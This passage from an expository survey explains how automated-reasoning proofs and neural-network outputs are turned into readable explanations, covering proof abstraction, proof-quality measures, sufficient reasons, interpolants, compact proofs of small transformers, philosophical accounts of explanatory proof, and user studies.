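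McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva also suggest using one prover to explain another's rules. A fast prover may use rules that few people can read, and a second prover can justify them with more natural ones. This is legitimate in logic because the second proof is as valid as the first, even if the fast prover took different steps. It works less well for an annotator, because a second program that reaches the label "person" by readable rules gives only a post hoc explanation of the annotator's output.

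### Proofs at the level of definitions

Inference Web's approach drew on earlier work in mathematics. Huang (1993), in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, found that textbooks justify the steps of a proof at three levels. At the logic level, a step applies a rule such as modus ponens. At the assertion level, it applies a definition, axiom or theorem, as in "*a* is in *U* and *U* is a subset of *F*, so *a* is in *F* by the definition of subset". At the proof level, which is comparatively rare, a textbook justifies a whole passage at once, for example by its similarity to a proof the reader knows.

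The subset step is class inheritance expressed in terms of sets. At the logic level, a prover substitutes the two sets into the definition of a subset, takes one direction of its "if and only if", applies that to the fact that *U* is a subset of *F*, substitutes *a*, and applies modus ponens again. Textbook writers almost never spell out these steps.

Huang's program breaks each definition into its parts and generates the rules from them, so nobody has to write a pattern for each definition. For example, the definition of subset also yields the rule that if *a* is in *U* but not in *F*, then *U* is not a subset of *F*. Huang proved that a finite set of such rules covers all the ways of applying a given definition or theorem.

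The program goes through a proof from the beginning. For each line, it checks whether the line follows from earlier lines in its own derivation by a single application of a definition or theorem. If so, it replaces the line's justification with that single step and links the line directly to those earlier lines. At the end, it deletes every line that the conclusion no longer depends on.

Huang's main example is a proof that a group and any subgroup of it have the same unit element (the element that leaves others unchanged, as 1 does in multiplication). The program cut a machine-generated proof from 134 lines to 15, of which 11 are at the assertion level. Expanding those 11 in the most direct way gives 43 lines, so much of the original must have been detours. A reader who expanded the short proof this way would therefore get a cleaner proof than the one the machine found. This helps someone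 learning group theory, but someone trying to find out what the prover did needs the original, which Inference Web keeps.

The program usually removed about two thirds of the lines from proofs that were already neat. It did poorly on machine-generated proofs by contradiction, where most lines derive only that something is impossible. It removed about a third of the lines from these proofs, and Huang considered what remained still too tedious.

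### Measuring which proof is best

If a reasoner can prove a conclusion in several ways, choosing a good proof at the start may be better than shortening a bad one. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) examines how hard it is to find a good proof in description logics, the family of logics behind OWL.

They represent a proof as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each edge is an inference step that joins any number of premises to one conclusion. A reasoner first produces a graph of all the steps it might use, much like a PML graph in which node sets have several inference steps. A proof is a part of this graph with no cycles, one final conclusion, and at most one step leading to each point.

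If every crab dish is a seafood dish and every seafood dish goes with a white wine, then every crab dish goes with a white wine. Combining this with the first premise gives the conclusion that every crab dish is a seafood dish that goes with a white wine. The proof uses the first premise twice, so the first two measures in the table differ. The last column applies when the reasoner has already produced the graph of possible steps and the graph is of manageable size. The entry for justification size comes from Borgwardt (2026), in *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*.

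| Measure | What it counts | Crab-dish proof | Can a program find the best proof in polynomial time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Statements, each counted once | 4 | Not by any known method |
| Tree size | Statements, counted again whenever the proof reuses them | 5 | Yes |
| Depth | Steps on the longest path to the conclusion | 2 | Yes |
| Justification size | Different premises at the start | 2 | Not by any known method |

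(Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so it doesn't double with each additional statement.)

Size is harder to minimize than tree size because lines shared between parts of a proof count only once. Suppose a conclusion needs both *A* and *B*. The only proof of *B* uses a lemma that takes 10 lines, plus one line for *B* itself. *A* has a separate proof of 6 lines, but it also follows from the lemma in one line. Choosing the shortest proof of each gives 6 + 11 + 1 = 18 lines. Proving *A* from the lemma gives only 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, even though that proof of *A* would take 11 lines on its own. A program therefore has to consider *B* when it chooses a proof of *A*.

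Tree size does not reflect the saving, since it counts the lemma twice. The program can therefore find the smallest proof of each statement separately and add up the sizes. It starts from the premises and always settles the remaining statement with the smallest proof next, as Dijkstra's algorithm does with distances when it finds the shortest route on a map. To minimize depth, the program follows the same procedure but takes the largest of the premises' depths and adds one.

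The difference between size and tree size may not matter much in practice. Borgwardt reports that, for proofs from a 2015 collection of ontologies, the proof with the smallest size also had the smallest tree size. Richer logics, such as those that let a program read a relation in both directions, pose a more serious problem. The graph of possible steps in these logics can be exponentially large, and finding even the shallowest proof can take exponential time.

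A short proof can also be unclear. If a reasoner could use any valid step, the best proof by most of these measures would go straight from the premises to the conclusion. Alrabbaa and colleagues describe this as a radical form of abstraction. It is fine for the crab dish, but in one comparison that Borgwardt presents, the average number of premises was 10.7 and the largest was 25. Few people could see why a twelfth statement follows from eleven others. The measures therefore only make sense once someone has decided which steps are small enough to allow.

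Alrabbaa and colleagues also require every step to be sound, which excludes IBM's text annotators, so an annotator's output could enter the proof only as a premise. Many of their measures start with a penalty for each premise, and a designer could account for an annotator's reliability by giving doubtful premises a higher penalty. The program would then tend to choose proofs that avoided them. But if every proof needed the same doubtful premise, the reader could not tell from the penalty what was wrong with that premise.

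### Who decides what to hide

Size and depth are measures for comparing whole proofs. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, revised 2025) proposes also grading explanations of inferences in ordinary language by how much detail they give. For example, if a program infers "a person is playing an instrument" from "a man is playing a guitar", a coarse explanation might only mark the words that matter. A finer one would add that a man is a person and a guitar is an instrument, and the finest would be the complete proof. A user could then request a particular level of detail, but someone still has to choose the level.

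In Inference Web, people make these choices when they write the patterns. The registry has an editor for derived rules, and Furtado and colleagues built more tools for creating patterns, which they demonstrated on an example from intelligence analysis. The program that produced explanations was still unfinished in 2003. It could handle some proofs automatically, but others needed tactics that did not yet exist.

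Whoever writes a pattern has to guess which steps readers will want to skip, and readers differ. Suppose the Wine Agent's ontology states that crab is a subclass of shellfish and shellfish is a subclass of seafood. The full proof then includes the line "TonysSpecialty is shellfish". A pattern that merges both levels of inheritance would remove this line, which suits someone choosing a wine, but a guest with a shellfish allergy would need to see it.

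Sometimes several patterns fit the same steps, and the program has to choose among them. Furtado and colleagues gave the abstractor a set of strategies for applying patterns. Huang's program picks the rule that deletes the most lines. This can leave the final proof longer than another choice would have, but Huang found that this rarely happened. Deleting the most lines would also remove the line about shellfish.

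Some newer methods don't use patterns. Borgwardt describes proofs that eliminate one term at a time until only the terms in the conclusion remain. For example, eliminating "shellfish" from the ontology leaves the statement that crab is a subclass of seafood. No one has to write a rule for this, but the program has to choose which term to eliminate first, and each elimination hides some detail.

Researchers have also tried asking language models to summarize the proof. In Borgwardt's example, a drone's operator needs a short warning about a critical situation, and the hard part is finding what matters in the proof. The models' outputs were inconsistent and sometimes included false statements. Unlike a derived rule, which always expands into the same steps, a generated sentence has no stored expansion, so the operator would have to check the warning against the proof.

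## Finding a shorter proof of a neural network's output

Inference Web's stored patterns don't help with the fever network, because the network's sums and maxima don't combine into steps that readers have a name for. A shorter proof therefore has to be found for each particular model, usually by search. Researchers have tried leaving out inputs that the output doesn't depend on, finding an intermediate statement that implies the output, and proving one claim about the whole model.

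### Leaving out inputs

The trace for the patient with a fever, a cough and no recent vaccination uses all three facts. But the network refers anyone with a fever and a cough, and the proof doesn't need to mention vaccination:

1. *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1, so *h*₁ = 2.
2. *x*₃ is at most 1, so *x*₃ − *x*₂ is at most 0 and *h*₂ = 0.
3. Therefore *s* = 3, and the output is "refer".

The values *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1 are a sufficient reason for the output. In general, let *f* be the model and *v* the input. A set *S* of input positions is sufficient if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every permitted input *x* that agrees with *v* on all the positions in *S*. It is minimal if removing any position would make it insufficient. Sufficiency depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so the clinic's decision tree, which gives the same eight answers as the network, has the same sufficient reasons.

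A program can find a minimal set by deletion. It starts with every input value fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, it asks a solver whether any input that agrees with the values still fixed gets a different output. If there is one, the program fixes the value again. For the fever network and the input (1, 1, 0), this takes three calls:

| Value to free | Values still fixed | Solver's answer | Result |
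| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ = 1 | *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | (0, 1, 0) gives "don't refer" | Keep |
| *x*₂ = 1 | *x*₁ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | No counterexample | Free |
| *x*₃ = 0 | *x*₁ = 1 | (1, 0, 1) gives "don't refer" | Keep |

One pass is enough. Freeing more values later only gives the solver more inputs to choose from, so an earlier counterexample remains a counterexample.

The result is {*x*₁ = 1, *x*₃ = 0}, which means the patient has a fever and no recent vaccination. If the program starts with *x*₃ instead, it gets {*x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1}. These are the only two minimal sets. Each is a sufficient reason for the network's output, even though the network performed only one calculation for this patient. The order in which the program tries the inputs determines which reason the doctor sees.

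*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, traces these explanations to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018). Abduction is reasoning from a conclusion to premises that would establish it. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve small datasets with 9 to 32 features. On average, a minimal explanation kept 60.5% of the features, and the better of their two solvers usually found it in under a second. One dataset recorded how members of Congress voted on 16 issues. Four separately trained networks all classified one member as Republican, and three to five of that member's votes were enough to fix the output.

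The explanations were less helpful for images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images from the MNIST collection. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to find and kept an average of 64% of the pixels. When the program tried to free pixels in order from the top left to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They acknowledge that this explanation is logically correct but gives some users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave a different explanation of the same output.

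### The cost of finding a sufficient reason

The deletion method needs one solver call per input, but a single call can be slow. Finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A minimal explanation is also not always the smallest. Suppose a clinic refers anyone who has a rash, or who has both a fever and a cough. For a patient with all three, "rash" and "fever and cough" are each sufficient reasons, and the deletion method will return the longer one if it frees the rash first. Finding the smallest is harder still. The problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which roughly means it would probably remain hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem in one step.

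Ignatiev and colleagues find the smallest explanation by collecting counterexamples. For the fever network, the search could go like this:

1. Fix nothing. The solver returns (0, 0, 0), which differs from the patient in fever and cough, so the explanation must include at least one of those.
2. Fix fever. The solver returns (1, 0, 1), so the explanation must include cough or vaccination.
3. Fix cough, the smallest choice that meets both requirements. The solver returns (0, 1, 0), so the explanation must include fever.
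4. Fix fever and cough. The solver finds no counterexample, and no smaller set meets all three requirements, so the search ends.

The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This method did not find a smallest explanation for any of the digits within an hour.

Other programs look for minimal explanations with fewer calls. Kolárik and colleagues describe a binary search that frees many inputs at once and narrows down which of them mattered. It takes roughly *k* log *m* calls to find an explanation that uses *k* of *m* inputs. For a 784-pixel image, an explanation of 50 pixels takes about 480 calls, compared with 784 for deletion. An explanation of 500 pixels takes about 4,800, so deletion takes fewer.

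In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) make each call easier by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range for each class's score that always contains the original network's score. If the chosen class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the merging may be the cause, so the program looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the counterexample changes that network's output, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

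The example network has three inputs and chooses class 2. With only the third input fixed, merging all three hidden neurons gives score ranges of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that class 2 always wins. Merging only two neurons gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the third input alone is a sufficient reason for the choice.

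The method finds the same explanation as ordinary deletion, but faster. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST, and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs. These explanations guarantee less than those of Ignatiev and colleagues, because they only let the free pixels change by a limited amount. They still guarantee more than explanations from programs that test by sampling. Anchors, a widely used program of that kind, was much faster, but only 25% of its explanations for MNIST and 17% for traffic signs were sufficient under the same limits. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

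### Finding an intermediate statement

A sufficient reason can only fix an input or leave it free. The fever network's behaviour has a simpler description that compares two inputs: it refers a patient who has a fever if *x*₂ is at least as large as *x*₃. The proof is short:

1. *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃, so *h*₂ = 0.
2. *x*₁ = 1, so *h*₁ = 1 + *x*₂, which is at least 1.
3. Therefore *s* is at least 1, and the output is "refer".

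This one proof covers all three kinds of patient that the network refers. Each of the two sufficient reasons covers only two of them.

The condition "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃" is an example of a Craig interpolant. Suppose two sets of statements, *A* and *B*, contradict each other. An interpolant is a statement *I* such that:

- *A* implies *I*;
- *I* contradicts *B*; and
- *I* uses only terms that occur in both *A* and *B*.

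For example, let *A* be "Vance is in Lyon" and "if he is in Lyon, he is in France". Let *B* be "if he is in France, he is in Europe" and "he is not in Europe". The interpolant is "Vance is in France". It leaves out Lyon, which *B* doesn't mention, but still contradicts *B*.

A program can get the interpolant from a proof of the contradiction. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains that the program keeps the structure of the proof and changes only the labels. In one common version, it first labels each statement in *A* with the part that *B* could also express, which is "false" for "Vance is in Lyon" and "he is in France" for the conditional. It labels each statement in *B* "true". When a step of the proof eliminates a term that only *A* uses, the program joins the labels with "or". Otherwise it uses "and". Eliminating Lyon gives "false or he is in France", which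 simplifies to "he is in France". The remaining steps join this to "true" with "and", which doesn't change it.

For a neural network, *A* can be the input values, and *B* can be the network's equations, the permitted ranges and the statement that the output differs from the one the network gave. *A* and *B* share only the inputs, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs that still guarantees the output. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues at the University of Lugano use this method in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025).

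Kolárik and colleagues compare the possible explanations on a small network whose three inputs range from 0 to 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), the conditions below all guarantee the same output. The last column shows the share of all possible inputs that each condition covers.

| Type of explanation | Condition | Share covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient reason | *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ = 3 | 0% (a line) |
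| Intervals | *x*₁ ≥ 1 and *x*₃ ≥ 3 | 18.75% |
| Relation between inputs | *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

The relation is also the easiest to prove. The network's other hidden neuron computes max(0, −*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃). Since *x*₂ is at most 4, it outputs zero whenever *x*₁ + *x*₃ is at least 4. The network then always chooses the first class.

### Interpolants for larger networks

The conditions are rarely this simple on real data. Labbaf and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to predict heart-attack risk from 13 facts about a patient. The table gives averages per patient, and its last row shows one of their five interpolation methods.

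| Explanation | Solver calls | Equations and inequalities | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient reason | 13 | 8.1 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 40.4 | 9.3 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant | 1 | 51.0 | 0.04 s |

The interpolant needs only one call because the program takes it from a single proof. But an average of 51 conditions is a lot to read, especially as one inequality can combine all 13 facts. Removing unnecessary conditions and using another interpolation method cut the average to 3.8, but raised the time from 0.04 to about 17 seconds. For the two other networks, which estimated obesity levels and recognised MNIST digits, this full reduction ran out of time.

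The choice of method also matters because an interpolant can be uninformative. For example, the original input values are an interpolant, since they imply themselves and contradict *B*. One method freed no features on any dataset, so its explanations covered only patients with identical values. The method with the most general results, however, produced an average of 67,331 conditions per image for an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons.

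Labbaf and colleagues can also ask a narrower question by fixing all but two of a patient's facts and plotting the relation between those two. In one plot, high risk goes with greater age and lower blood pressure. They write that some of these relations resemble real-world phenomena, but a doctor might question this one, since high blood pressure is the familiar risk factor. The proof guarantees only that the network behaves this way for patients who share the fixed values.

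In their tests, enlarging the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels had little effect on the time to compute an interpolant, but it sharply slowed VeriX, a program that frees pixels one by one. Increasing the number of 50-neuron hidden layers from one to four slowed the interpolation program more than VeriX. The networks that can be handled by methods guaranteeing the output over the whole permitted range of inputs have thus grown from about 20 hidden neurons in 2018 to about 200 in 2025.

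### Interpolants that hold most of the time

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, gives up certainty to get shorter explanations. He chooses a set of variables between the input and the output, such as the neurons in one hidden layer, and looks for a statement *I* about them that satisfies

P(*I* given *A*) ≥ α and P(*B* given *I*) ≥ α.

Here *A* is the input, *B* is the network's output and α is a chosen level of certainty, such as 0.98. In this version *B* is the conclusion itself, not its denial. The program estimates the probabilities from a collection of images. It builds *I* from simple bounds, such as "neuron 42 is at most 0.2", and adds bounds until the statement predicts the output well enough.

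For an MNIST network, about three of the 4,732 units in a hidden layer were enough to predict the output "7" with 98% precision. But few readers would know what those units respond to, so McMillan looked for a second interpolant in the pixels that each unit depends on. These explanations used an average of 12.4 pixels. For sevens, they usually marked the sharp corner at the upper right and required a dark area around it.

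Twelve pixels are much easier to take in than the 500 of Ignatiev and colleagues, although the networks and tasks were different. The numbers probably differ mainly because a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible image, including patterns of dots that no one would ever write, while a statistical interpolant only has to work for images like those in the collection.

Even that weaker guarantee is hard to check for such specific explanations. When McMillan tested 1,000 of the pixel explanations on 40,000 other images, 51% matched no image, so he couldn't measure their precision. The rest predicted the network's output correctly 99.6% of the time on average. He also warns that an interpolant is a statistical explanation, not a causal one. The network might ignore the corner of the seven and use something else that usually occurs with it.

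### Proving how well the whole model works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a model gives the right answer for at least a certain share of its inputs. They use mechanistic interpretability to work out how the trained network does its task, then use what they learned to shorten the proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each model has one attention head, which gives every number in the sequence a weight and combines information from the numbers according to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and that the head then copies the numbers with the most weight. For the sequence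 10, 10, 10, 11, the 11 gets about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the total weight, so the model should answer 11.

This description isn't yet a proof, because other parts of the model could interfere. The proofs consist of a general argument, written once, that a certain program never returns a figure above a model's true accuracy, and a record of running that program on the model's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

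The longest proof checks all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter one checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the model is right on 5, 20, 63, 12 if it is right whenever the 5 and the 20 are both replaced by 5s, or both by 20s, in any order and with any extra copies of 63 or 12. This is because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. Still shorter proofs set separate limits on what each part of the model can do. The table gives rounded averages over the 151 models.

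| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Use at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Limit each part separately | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column is the paper's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure the proof relies on is correct. Trying every sequence assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

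Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding of the model. The relation isn't strict, as the last two rows show, and 100 of the 102 proofs are variants of one approach. The researchers also understood the model before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Still, a short proof with a good guarantee is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the attention head, because a proof based on a wrong description would usually give a poor guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely.

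The shorter proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy for a model that is right 99.92% of the time, and some proofs of similar length guarantee about 30% or practically nothing. The guarantees are weak because every simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

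*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations found by other methods. It cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the approach.

A guarantee of accuracy also requires an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is exactly defined, so the proof establishes that the answers are correct. No formula defines which patients need a doctor, so a similar proof for the fever network could only show how often the network agrees with some written rule. People would have to judge the rule separately.

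### Training examples as premises

In *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum et al., 2025), the premises are a few of the training examples, and the conclusion is a claim about the new case itself. The examples serve as a certificate because every rule of a certain kind that fits them gives the new case the same label.

Suppose doctors refer patients whose temperature is above some threshold, but nobody knows the threshold. The training examples include a patient at 38.1 °C whom a doctor correctly referred. A new patient is at 38.6 °C. Any threshold rule that refers the first patient also refers the second, so this one example proves that the new patient should be referred. If one of the training labels might be wrong, the proof needs two such examples, because a rule that didn't refer the new patient would have to disagree with both.

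The same idea works for rules that use several measurements. Suppose the right rule is a straight line on a chart of temperature against heart rate, with patients who need a doctor on one side and those who don't on the other. If a new patient's point lies inside a triangle formed by three patients who needed a doctor, no straight line can separate the new patient from all three, so those three examples prove that the new patient needs a doctor too. With *d* measurements, *d* + 1 positive examples are enough for a proof whenever the new point lies in the convex hull of the positive examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

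The certificate is short, and a doctor can look up the three patients, but the proof assumes that the right rule is a straight line. If the risk is high at both very low and very high temperatures, the certificate can be wrong even though every example is correct. Some cases also have no certificate. If the nearest examples are a patient at 37.2 °C who didn't need a doctor and one at 38.1 °C who did, a patient at 37.6 °C needs a doctor under some thresholds that fit both examples but not under others.

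Allowing more complicated rules makes the assumption more likely to be true, but it also makes certificates rarer. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every new case, some network would fit all the examples and still give the other answer.

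## When a proof explains and when it only certifies

People shorten proofs because they assume that a proof can be correct and still explain very little. In *Explanation by Automated Reasoning Using the Isabelle Infrastructure Framework*, however, Kammüller (2021) proposes explaining machine-learning results with interactive theorem provers, programs that check a proof as a person builds it. He writes that reasoning is a natural way of explaining and also "the most complete possible one", because it provides a mathematical proof on a formal model.

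His premises are that the purest way to explain why something solves a problem is to give a precise argument, and that a precise argument is equivalent to a sound proof in a formal model of the subject. His examples come from security, and none involves a learned model. One is a coronavirus warning app. If a phone keeps the same temporary identifier when its owner moves to a new place, an attacker can identify the owner. The steps of the attack explain why the app has to change the identifier as soon as the owner moves. This is a good explanation, probably because the steps are things that people and phones do.

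One objection to the premise about formal models is that a model contains only what somebody put into it. If the app also leaks its users' identities in a way the model leaves out, no proof in the model will show it. Kammüller accepts that someone has to add whatever is missing. The fever network's six-step trace has the same limit, since it is a complete derivation of "refer" but describes only the network, not illness.

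The premise about precise arguments has a different problem. A reader could check all six steps of the trace without noticing that vaccination makes no difference for this patient. The shorter proof, which uses only the fever and the cough, makes this obvious. Both proofs are logically complete, so completeness can't be what makes the shorter one a better explanation.

Inference Web's designers defined an explanation as a proof transformed into something the user can understand. In *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, McGuinness, Glass and colleagues similarly describe their software as generating formal justifications and converting them into user-friendly explanations. By this standard, the three-line proof that TonysSpecialty is seafood is a better explanation for a diner than the five-line original, although it contains less.

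But people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The pattern that hid the line identifying Fred Center with F. W. Center would make the case against the CEO easier to follow but also wrong. So the definition needs a test of understanding, such as whether the reader can tell what would change the conclusion.

### Showing that and showing why

Philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that show only that a theorem is true from proofs that also show why. Mark Steiner and Marc Lange have both tried to define the difference, and one of Lange's examples illustrates it. On a calculator, the keys 1 to 9 form a square. If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards, the resulting number, such as 123321, is divisible by 37.

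One proof is to try them all. Eight lines and two directions give 16 numbers, and each is divisible by 37. This proves the claim, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

The other proof uses the fact that the digits on every line are evenly spaced, so they are *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The number is then

100,000*a* + 10,000(*a* + *d*) + 1,000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a* = 111,111*a* + 12,210*d* = 1,221(91*a* + 10*d*),

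and 1,221 is 37 × 33.

For Steiner, an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something in the theorem, so that one can see the result change when the property does. Here that property is even spacing. The number 124421, whose digits come from an unevenly spaced line, leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37. Lange puts more weight on what strikes us about the theorem, which here is that all 16 numbers have the same divisor. The algebra derives this from something else they have in common.

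Some proofs that mathematicians find illuminating don't seem to depend on one characteristic property, which is a problem for Steiner's account. Lange's account has trouble because different people are struck by different things. For example, someone who only wants to know whether 987789 is divisible by 37 needs one division and no algebra.

Running the fever network on all eight inputs is like doing the 16 divisions, since nothing connects the eight cases. The proof that starts from "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃" identifies what the three kinds of referred patient share: the neuron that counts against a referral is inactive. Marabou's proofs about aircraft networks mostly just certify. An engineer who needs to know that no dangerous input exists can rely on tens of thousands of lists of multipliers without learning why there isn't one. (The compact proofs of small transformers are closer to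 the algebra, since they rely on structure that researchers found in the models.)

There may also be no explanatory proof. If 16 unrelated numbers all happened to be divisible by 37, the best proof would be the 16 divisions. Some of what a trained network does may likewise be provable only by checking each case.

### Whether a model is a mathematical object

Steiner and Lange were writing about theorems, and a model's output is not obviously a theorem. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that philosophers should nevertheless understand explanations of machine learning by analogy with explanations in mathematics. Most have used theories of scientific explanation instead, which are often about causes. His argument is roughly this:

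1. A machine-learning system is an abstract, mathematical object.
2. To explain a fact is to show what it depends on, or in other words what would have been different if something else had been.
3. Mathematical facts can depend on one another in this way without any causes.
4. Therefore, accounts of mathematical explanation can apply to machine-learning systems.

In support of premise 1, Buijsman points out that training fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs. The result is also software, and he follows philosophers who regard software as a specification that many computers can carry out, not as any one of those computers. The main objection is that something physical clearly happens when a hospital's computer processes a mammogram. He quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who describe each layer's operations as causal processes. He replies that the causes belong to the particular computer,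 which can break down without any change to the specification.

This reply doesn't settle which function the specification describes. Rounding, for example, can make the fever network refer a kind of patient it otherwise would not. An explanation of such a referral has to mention the rounding, so the mathematical object has to be the rounded function. If a faulty memory chip caused the referral, the explanation has to be physical.

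A rival to premise 2 is the unificationist view that explaining means bringing many cases under one pattern of argument, whether or not we can use the pattern to work out what would happen if conditions changed. Buijsman leaves this option open. The choice hardly matters for the fever network, because the proof from "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃" unifies the three cases and also shows which changes would make no difference.

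The objection to premise 3 is that mathematical facts couldn't have been different, so it is hard to make sense of what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Buijsman uses a proposal by Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who consider impossible situations in which a mathematical truth fails and ask which of them are most like the real one. Explaining a model usually doesn't require impossible situations, because one can run the model on a different input. For example, running the fever network on (1, 1, 1) shows what it would have done if the patient had been vaccinated.

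A more serious worry is that an equation doesn't show the direction of explanation, which runs from input to output. For the patient (1, 1, 0), removing the fever is the only single change that leads to "don't refer". So in a sense, if the output had been "don't refer", the patient would have had no fever, even though the network's output doesn't explain the fever.

One answer is that the backward statement has no definite truth value, because a different output could usually come from many different inputs. Buijsman rejects this, partly because of Lange's criticisms. Existing programs can find the nearest input with a different output, and they can return a single answer once someone has defined "nearest". He appeals instead to the order in which a program runs. It reads the input before it computes the output, and changing the output midway would not change the input.

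That is a reasonable answer, but it gets the direction from the way computers execute programs, which is close to the causal story that premise 1 set aside. Buijsman is willing to say that different explanations get their direction from different places. He has to, because some mathematical explanations of machine learning involve no order of execution. His example is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men. Outside some special cases, any test that estimates a person's risk must then have at least one of three faults:

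- its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex;
- it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk;
- it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk.

The theorem explains why developers who remove one fault keep running into another, whatever model they use. Here a proof about learned models does explain something, but it is a pattern across many models. Buijsman himself considers proofs less applicable to a single output, because there we want to explain an output and not a theorem. Even if we treat "the network outputs 'refer' for (1, 1, 0)" as a small theorem, its proof doesn't state how the output depends on the input. To learn this for *x*₃, a reader would have to change it to 1, rework the steps, and find that *h*₂ is still 0 and *s* is still 3.

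### What readers do with proofs

Whether real readers do this kind of work is an empirical question, and most of the studies have asked people which proofs they like.

The Inference Web group's early evidence came from CALO, a personal assistant that 22 organisations worked on with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. CALO learned some of its procedures, and the group recorded its tasks in PML. If a user asked why it was collecting quotes, it could reply that this was part of buying a laptop. McGuinness and colleagues report that ten people at the research institute SRI used CALO for about two weeks and then answered open and ranking questions about trust. Most were wary of how opaque it was and wanted to verify even results that looked reasonable. Many also wanted to know where its information came from.

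Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, identified eight themes that affected test users' trust in CALO. They concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns. Interviews like these are good for finding out what people want to ask, but they can't establish that the answers would help anyone notice when CALO was wrong.

In *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four studies to test whether people understood description logic proofs shown as trees or as running text. They expected the display that worked best to depend on a person's logical ability.

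| Participants | Task | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 students who knew some logic | Talk through four medical proofs, long or short, as trees or text | Ratings and rankings of difficulty | Short proofs seemed easier in either format |
| 101 people online | Decide what follows from some statements, and fill a gap in a proof | Correct answers out of 24, compared with a general reasoning test | The reasoning test accounted for 30% of the variation |
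| 173 people online | Answer questions about proofs as trees or text, interactive or static | Correct answers out of 12, and rankings | People ranked trees above text but didn't answer better with them |
| 108 people online | Answer questions about simpler proofs, as trees or text | Correct answers out of 6 | The reasoning test no longer predicted scores, so the planned comparison by ability fell through |

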